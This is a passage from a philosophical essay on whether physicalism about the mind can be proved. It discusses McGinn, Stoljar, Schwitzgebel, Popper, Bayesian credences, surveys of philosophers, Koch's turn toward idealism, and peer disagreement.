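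Many theists would say that facts about human minds have no bearing on whether God exists. Few people came to believe in God by noticing that they had souls and generalising. Theists are more likely to appeal to the existence and order of the universe, to revelation or to religious experience, and Melnyk's argument doesn't address these reasons. They can add that if God created everything physical, He couldn't have depended on a brain to do so, whatever is true of His creatures. Some Christian philosophers are physicalists about human beings. Peter van Inwagen, for example, thinks we are wholly physical organisms and that our hope of life after death rests on God's power to bring those organisms back to life, so he expects human minds to need bodies in the next world too.

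## Proof, belief and the limits of what can be known

People who say that nobody has proved physicalism may mean that nobody has deduced it from premises everyone must accept, that no experiment has ruled out its rivals, or that the evidence still leaves room for reasonable doubt. Evidence could remove reasonable doubt without a deduction or a decisive experiment, as it did for the claim that smoking causes cancer.

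### Deductions, experiments and reasonable doubt

Valid deductions are easy to come by. David Lewis and David Armstrong independently offered one in the 1960s, which Lycan sets out roughly like this:

1. Pain is whatever state plays a certain role: injuries typically cause it, and it typically causes wincing, crying out and so on.
2. The state that plays this role is the firing of C-fibres.
3. So pain is the firing of C-fibres.

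Lewis and Armstrong thought we know the first premise just by having the concept of pain. Lycan, although he is a materialist, thinks a dualist should never accept it. Keith Campbell and others pointed out that a state of some creature, or even of an assembly of beer cans, could play the role without feeling like anything. To a dualist, pain is primarily what feels like pain, and we had to learn from experience that injuries cause it. Lycan also objects to the word "the" in the second premise. Someone who thinks that C-fibres and a non-physical pain both cause the wincing will say two states play the role. Lycan finds that view silly, but he knows of no evidence against it except that it is less simple.

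He has a similar complaint about the argument from causal closure. One of its premises is that experiences have physical effects, which epiphenomenalists deny. Papineau defends this premise by appealing to the simplicity of a theory that unifies mind and brain. The argument is valid, but people who don't trust simplicity as a guide to truth can reject it.

The dualists' deductions also rest on disputed premises. The zombie argument is valid, but many physicalists deny that whatever we can conceive of is possible. To avoid disputed premises, a physicalist would probably have to deduce experience from physical facts, which the epistemic gap has so far prevented. A dualist would have to show that no future scientist could close the gap, and also that a permanent gap in our understanding means there is something non-physical in the world, and nobody has shown either.

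Experiments can't prove physicalism, because a dualist who believes in strict laws linking mental states to physical ones expects the same results as an identity theorist. For the same reason, they can't prove that kind of dualism. Experiments could in principle show that other opponents of physicalism are right, for example if resuscitated patients regularly described pictures hidden above their beds, but none has.

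Juries convict people without a deduction or a decisive experiment. But if DNA from a crime scene matches a defendant whose identical twin was also in town that night, the match is excellent evidence against both brothers and no reason to convict one rather than the other. Evidence from brain damage, electrodes and anaesthetics puts it beyond reasonable doubt that the experiences of living people depend on their brains, but leaves reasonable doubt about physicalism, because dualism with strict laws linking brain and experience fits the same evidence.

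### Why the question might be beyond us

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) argues that the problem has a solution that human beings will never find. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It might notice that the behaviour of ordinary objects needs explaining, but it could never think of atoms, so the physical world would always mystify it.

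McGinn believes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains consciousness, and that our minds cannot grasp P. We might look for P by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain shows us things in space and how they change, which we can explain without mentioning experience. He concludes that we cannot find P in either way. On this view, consciousness is not miraculous and seems so only because of the limits of our minds.

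He adds an argument about bats, which navigate by echoes. To understand a theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences, we would have to understand what those experiences are like, and we can't. But this shows at most that we can't understand the theory of bat experiences. We know what our own pains are like, so the argument gives us no reason to think that a theory of human pain is beyond our understanding.

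The argument from the two routes is stronger, though it has critics too. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, says that McGinn offers an intuition instead of an argument, which leaves his critics no premises to reject. That seems too harsh, since McGinn does argue by elimination, but his argument works only if there is no third route. Physicists arrived at quarks partly by looking for mathematical patterns, without having perceived a quark or found one by introspection. McGinn would say that quarks still explain things we observe in space, whereas P would have to explain something else. This is close to Chalmers's claim that facts about structure and dynamics lead only to more facts about structure and dynamics, and physicalists who reject that claim have no reason to accept McGinn's.

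*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) describes a different gap, between what we can grasp intuitively and what we can know. Nobody can picture an electron that has no definite position, but physicists can write down and test a theory of such electrons. We might likewise discover the correct theory of consciousness and still find it baffling.

McGinn is surprisingly confident that P, the property of the brain that would explain consciousness, exists. He thinks it implausible that the link between brain and experience is a brute fact, because accepting that would be too much like accepting miracles. Chalmers thinks a psychophysical law would be no more miraculous than the law of gravity. If Chalmers is right, people can't find P because there is no such property, and we would be just as puzzled as we are now.

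In *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), Daniel Stoljar offers a less pessimistic explanation. He suggests that we don't yet know some of the non-experiential facts that bear on experience, and that these facts may be physical. He imagines intelligent slugs living on a mosaic whose tiles are triangles and pie-shaped segments. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles but not the segments that make up the circles. A slug philosopher could imagine a copy of the mosaic with the same triangles and no circles, and might conclude that circles are something over and above the basic tiles. The slug would be wrong only because it doesn't know about the segments. Similarly, Stoljar thinks that when we imagine zombies we leave out facts we have never heard of, so we aren't imagining complete physical copies of ourselves.

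Broad's mistake about chemistry is a good precedent for Stoljar's view, since Broad also lacked the relevant physics. But anyone can answer a difficult argument by saying that unknown facts would refute it, and Stoljar can't say what the missing facts are. The facts also have to be of the right kind. If they are more facts about structure and dynamics, Chalmers will say they won't help explain consciousness. If they are facts about the inner nature of matter, Stoljar's view comes close to Russellian monism, which many people would hesitate to call physicalism. Stoljar can reply that we can hardly say what kind of fact we are missing. That is reasonable, but it weakens arguments for physicalism as well as those against it, because someone who is ignorant of relevant facts can't be very sure which side they support.

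In "The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind" (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that every well-developed theory of how minds fit into the world is both bizarre (contrary to common sense) and dubious (the evidence doesn't compel us to believe it). He has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, since it is a large, complicated system that processes information and responds to its surroundings. Dualists have to say which animals have immaterial minds. They can draw a line somewhere between apes and insects, which looks arbitrary, or they can credit worms with such minds or deny them to dogs. Idealists have to say that mountains are mental. Since one of these theories or something like them must be true, Schwitzgebel concludes that something crazy is true, though we can't tell what.

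This is a useful corrective for anyone who rejects dualism because it sounds odd. But bizarre theories often turn out to be true, as physicists found with the theory that moving clocks run slow. So bizarreness gives little guidance, and the important claim is that all the theories are dubious. A theory can be dubious in Schwitzgebel's sense and still be much more probable than its rivals. Someone who gave physicalism a credence of 0.7 and divided the rest among five other theories could agree that nothing compels her to be a physicalist and still think physicalism far more probable than any of the others.

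### What physicalists admit

Physicalists have often admitted that they lack a proof. Smart wrote in 1959 that he "just cannot believe" that everything except sensations could be explained in terms of physics, and he called this a confession of faith. Lycan agrees but points out that refusing to believe something is not an argument against it. He also notes that Place and Gilbert Ryle, two of the best-known critics of dualism in the 1940s and 1950s, offered no argument for materialism itself. The philosopher Tyler Burge has gone further and compared materialism to a political or religious ideology. Lycan calls this an overstatement but admits that his own faith in materialism rests on "science-worship".

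Lycan wrote *Giving Dualism its Due* after a seminar in which he played a committed dualist as energetically as he could. He writes that his materialism has never wavered in forty years, and that he has always held his opponents to a higher standard than himself, dismissing dualism until someone produced a valid deduction from premises he had to accept.

Lycan thinks simplicity is a reason to prefer a theory, but only when nearly everything else is equal, and he denies that it is equal here. He says the mind doesn't seem physical at all to anyone "uncontaminated by neuroscience". He also doubts that the correlations Smart relied on exist outside a few cases. Many people might believe that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square, but neuroscientists have found nothing that all the believers' brains have in common, and he doesn't expect them to.

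Pollack, in *Tiebreaker*, a blog post about the paper, replies that if Lycan has shown the evidence to be level, everything else *is* equal and simplicity may decide the matter. He adds that dualists need a new contortion to answer each objection, which makes their view as a whole look unlikely. The second point is a good one against substance dualism, the version Lycan was defending. Lycan's answer to the first would be that "level" doesn't mean "indistinguishable". Two suspects may be equally likely to be guilty for different reasons, and a simpler story about one of them wouldn't be grounds for convicting that one.

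The mathematician W. K. Clifford thought it was always wrong to believe something more firmly than the evidence supports. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) he described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship isn't seaworthy, talks himself into trusting it, and collects the insurance money when it sinks with everyone on board. Clifford said the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

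William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that people want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, and that someone who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing. He thought we may go beyond the evidence when it can't settle a question and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A live choice is between options we could really accept, and a forced choice is one we can't avoid making. For example, people who won't trust anyone without proof that it is safe will have few friends, so for them waiting amounts to choosing.

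James's conditions don't fit physicalism very well. The choice is live for many people, but hardly anyone is forced to make it, since someone can have a credence of 0.6 in physicalism and get on with life. Doctors can decide how to treat an unresponsive patient without settling the question, and neuroscientists don't have to settle it either. Koch says in a Beshara Magazine interview, *Christof Koch* (2026), that the research programme he began with Crick didn't depend on whether the researcher was a physicalist, a dualist or an idealist. Someone may have a more personal reason to care, such as a hope or fear of surviving death, but James's permission to believe would then extend to dualists as much as to physicalists.

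Lycan's excuse is that no philosopher has ever proportioned belief to evidence, "if only because we have not got any evidence". The joke is partly true, but philosophers can at least say how confident they are. If a physicalist feels certain but their arguments support a credence of 0.7, the honest answer when asked is 0.7.

### Promissory materialism

In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neuroscientist John Eccles, Karl Popper used the name "promissory materialism" for the view that materialism isn't established yet but future brain research will establish it. David Lewis made a similar promise in a sentence that *In Defence of Interactionism* uses as an epigraph. He predicted that dualism would "in due time" become incredible because of "the continuing advance of physicalistic explanation". Popper thought that such promises give us no reason to believe materialism now, and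 that they protect it from criticism, since a critic who points to something unexplained is always told that future research will explain it.

Scientists often accept a theory on the promise that its gaps will be filled later, and they are sometimes right to. When Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, nobody understood how organisms pass on their characteristics, and biologists who accepted his theory had to trust that somebody would find out. Whether to trust such a promise depends on the field's record so far. Brain researchers have a good record of explaining abilities, such as recognising faces and controlling movement. If physicalists are promising to explain abilities like these, they deserve to be trusted.

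Researchers have a century of success in explaining mental abilities, but no such record of explaining why any brain activity feels like something. That success is weak evidence that they will explain feeling too, unless, as illusionists believe, explaining all the abilities would leave nothing else to explain. "In due time" is also too vague to serve as a deadline. A physicalist could answer much of Popper's complaint by saying what would count as progress and agreeing to lower her credence if researchers had made none by 2100.

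Identity theorists can reply that they haven't promised an explanation, because an identity doesn't need one, just as nobody has to explain why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Popper's charge then doesn't apply to their view, but the case for it has to rest on simplicity. Dualists also rely on promises, since Chalmers hopes for a small number of simple psychophysical laws whose existence we so far have to take on trust.

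### Physicalism as an attitude

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask for a proof, because physicalism isn't something that could be true or false. In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), Bas van Fraassen observed that materialists don't give up when physicists overturn their account of matter. They once thought that the world consisted of solid particles that push each other. When physicists introduced forces, and later fields, materialists accepted these and went on calling themselves materialists. Van Fraassen concluded that materialists keep the same attitude, or "stance", and mistake it for a belief about the world.

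Alyssa Ney developed the idea in "Physicalism as an Attitude" (2008). For her, being a physicalist is like having taken an oath to believe in whatever physics requires us to believe in, and nothing more. This avoids Hempel's dilemma, since someone can promise to follow physicists without knowing where they will go. It also fits what Smart and Lycan say about themselves, because a confession of faith makes more sense as a way to announce a commitment than as a way to support a theory.

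Stoljar thinks physicalism has to be a thesis. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on physicalism, he compares it to Berkeley's idealism, the claim that everything is mental, and separates the question of what it means to say that everything is physical from the question of whether this is true. He objects to the attitude view because people give evidence for physicalism and argue against it, which makes little sense if there is nothing to be right or wrong about. Mary's story, for example, is supposed to show that physicalism is false, which would be impossible if physicalism were an oath. Even if we used "physicalism" to name an attitude, we could still ask whether experiences are something over and above the physical, so the mind–body problem would remain.

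The oath also doesn't exclude physicalism's opponents. If physicists added Chalmers's laws to their theories, everyone who had taken the oath would have to accept them. A person who follows physics on every other subject can also reasonably ask why she should accept the "nothing more" part. The best answer is that following physics has served people well, but that is an inductive argument of the kind Melnyk gives, so the attitude needs the same evidence as the thesis.

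### One set of evidence, several credences

Suppose that two people agree about all the evidence in favour of physicalism, and agree that taken together it has a likelihood ratio of 3 (a number chosen only for illustration). They still end up in different places if they started in different places:

| Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
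| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 3 to 7 | 9 to 7 | 0.56 |

The person who began at 0.9 will now think physicalism is very probably true, at 0.96, and the person who began at 0.3 will think it slightly more likely than not. Both have judged the evidence and done the arithmetic correctly. The second person would need a likelihood ratio of 63, instead of 3, to reach 0.96.

More evidence would normally bring their views closer together. Four independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the second person's probability from 0.3 to 0.97. But further correlations between brain and experience won't do this once both have abandoned the looser kinds of dualism.

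People can have good reasons for their starting credence in physicalism. Someone who has spent years studying how physicists and biologists explained many mysteries may reasonably start high. Someone else may start low because pain seems to her, on reflection, nothing like an arrangement of cells. Lycan describes this as a difference of perspective, in which materialists look at other people's bodies and try to explain what they do, while dualists follow Descartes and start from their own experiences. Both are taking account of something real, and we have no formula for how much weight each should get.

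### What philosophers and other people think

The best figures on philosophers' opinions come from a 2020 online survey. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited (23 percent) completed it. On the general question about the mind, 51.9 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 32.1 percent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and the rest gave other answers. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, says that most philosophers and theorists think consciousness is purely physical but that a significant minority disagree. Among the philosophers surveyed, the majority for physicalism was narrow.

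Physicalists disagree among themselves on the more detailed questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 33 percent of those who answered the question about consciousness favoured functionalism, 13 percent the identity theory and 5 percent eliminativism, which denies that consciousness in the ordinary sense exists. Adding these together slightly overstates the number of physicalists, since a functionalist doesn't have to be a physicalist, though Lycan knows of only one who wasn't.

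| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are zombies possible? | Inconceivable 16%, conceivable but impossible 37%, possible 24% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%, no 30% |

Since 62 percent believe in a hard problem and only 32 percent reject physicalism, many physicalists must think the hard problem is real but does not refute their view.

We should treat the exact figures with some caution. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaint that the answers they offered often overlapped or left out something people wanted to say. For example, a Russellian monist who thinks the inner natures of physical things aren't experiences had no obvious answer to choose. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were also overrepresented among the people who replied. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for differences of this kind, support for dualism about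 consciousness fell from 19 to 15 percent of everyone asked, including those who skipped the question. The survey also grouped people who "accept" a view with those who "lean towards" it, so someone with a credence of 0.96 in physicalism and someone with a credence of 0.56 could both have counted as physicalists.

Results also depend on whom one asks. *Philosophy by Democracy* reports a small undated poll at an institute of the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American funding agency. Of the 28 people who said whether materialism is true about consciousness, 8 said yes or leaned that way, 15 said no or leaned that way, and 5 were agnostic with no leaning. The sample is too small to tell us much about philosophers in general, but 13 of the 28 called themselves agnostic, with or without a leaning. The 2020 figures make the profession look more decided, partly because of how the organisers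 grouped the answers.

*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a survey that asked members of the public the same questions about consciousness and digestion. People generally regarded digestion as physical, but their judgments about consciousness were mixed. This partly supports Lycan's remark about people uncontaminated by neuroscience, though if he were entirely right, the judgments would have been much less mixed.

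### Koch's change of mind

Few people have done more than Koch to persuade scientists to look for consciousness in the brain, but he no longer thinks physicalism is the best account of what they find. His change of mind has attracted attention partly because he lost a bet with Chalmers. In 1998 he wagered a case of wine that scientists would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded.

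Koch's lost bet is not evidence against physicalism, because a dualist could have made the same bet and lost it for the same reason. In the Beshara Magazine interview, Koch explains that he lost because researchers still disagreed about whether the activity important for consciousness is at the front or the back of the cortex. He distinguishes this disagreement from the hard problem, which he thinks would remain even if we knew exactly which neurons go with each experience.

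He gave his actual reasons in April 2026 at a symposium in Porto. His abstract in the programme, the Bial Foundation's *15ᵒ Simpósio* (2026), lists three difficulties for physicalism. The first is the explanatory gap. The second is that quantum mechanics has made "physical" hard to define, since many physicists no longer think that physical quantities always have definite values independent of an observer. He calls defining physicalism by a future physics "a promissory note devoid of content", which is one half of Hempel's dilemma. The third is that people come back from mystical and near-death experiences with deeply held beliefs that everything is mental or divine. He thinks we should therefore reconsider idealism and panpsychism.

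The explanatory gap may exist even if physicalism is true. The point about quantum mechanics would be serious if an "observer" had to be conscious, because consciousness would then play a part in basic physics. Koch acknowledges that physicists are still debating this, and that a large enough object, such as a measuring instrument, may count as an observer. In that case, quantum mechanics refutes only an old picture of matter, which physicalists have revised before.

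Koch's experiences seem to have influenced him most. He told the interviewers that he had taken psychedelic drugs, and that during one experience his sense of self vanished and only a bright light remained. He said a later mystical experience left him certain that only pure consciousness truly exists. Horgan, in *Famous Brain Scientist Loses His Mind*, reports that Koch was "totally confused" about the nature of reality afterwards and turned to Bernardo Kastrup, an idealist philosopher. Kastrup holds that there is one universal consciousness from which each of us is temporarily cut off. Koch compares people to whirlpools in an ocean, which last for a while and then dissolve back into the water.

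If idealism is true, people might well have experiences like this, in which their separate selves seem to dissolve. But if physicalism is true, we would also expect drugs that act on the brain's serotonin receptors to change how things seem, and a drug that can remove the sense of time can presumably also produce a sense of certainty. The experience is therefore about as likely under either view and barely favors one over the other, unless the person learned something during it that others could check. Koch himself says he could be deluded. According to ScienceAlert's *What If The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?*, he doesn't offer the experience as scientific evidence or dispute that the brain is essential to conscious experience, and he describes idealism as a metaphysical framework that researchers would have to turn into testable hypotheses.

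Physicalists shouldn't make too much of the drugs, though. The drugs explain why Koch had the experience, but his arguments are as good or bad as they were before he took anything. Jackson moved in the opposite direction, and his change of mind doesn't make his arguments any better or worse either. We may learn from a conversion which considerations a thoughtful person found persuasive, but we still have to judge those considerations.

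### Should disagreement lower our confidence?

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. This time, one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Both should become less sure of their answers, even the one who calculated correctly, because neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake.

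Some philosophers think that physicalists and dualists know the same arguments and are about equally clever. Since about a third of the profession rejects the majority view, they conclude that a physicalist with a credence of 0.96 is much too confident. Others, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that confidence should depend on how good the arguments are, and that someone who has assessed them correctly shouldn't give up her conclusion just because somebody else has assessed them badly.

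The restaurant case differs from the mind–body problem because the friends know each other's track record. Nobody knows which philosophers have usually been right about consciousness, because nobody has been able to check. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that their results are a guide to the truth, since they think it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on it.

The philosophers in the survey did not form their opinions independently, so those opinions count for far less than the same number of independent ones. Philosophers read the same books, learn from one another's teachers and share the assumptions of their time. The survey had 900 philosophers on the physicalist side and 556 on the other, a majority of 344. If each had only a 51 percent chance of being right and they had made up their minds independently, the odds in favour of physicalism would be about 950,000 to 1, which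 nobody should believe. Philosophers also seldom change their minds. When Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who had taken part in both 2009 and 2020, most views had gained or lost less than two percentage points of support.

Friends who disagree about a bill know that at least one of them has made a mistake. But the two people who started at 0.9 and 0.3 may both have reasoned correctly, if more than one starting point is reasonable. In the 2020 survey, about 70 percent of those who answered thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, a physicalist can learn that a careful colleague is at 0.56 without concluding that her own 0.96 is a mistake.

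She should still ask what her starting credence is based on. If she began at 0.9 because of what scientists had achieved elsewhere, her colleague may be able to show her that she is counting those achievements twice, once in her starting credence and again as evidence. If he began at 0.3 because pain doesn't seem like an arrangement of cells, she can ask him whether he would expect it to seem like one if it were. Either of them might then have a reason to change their credence that doesn't depend on how many philosophers are on each side.
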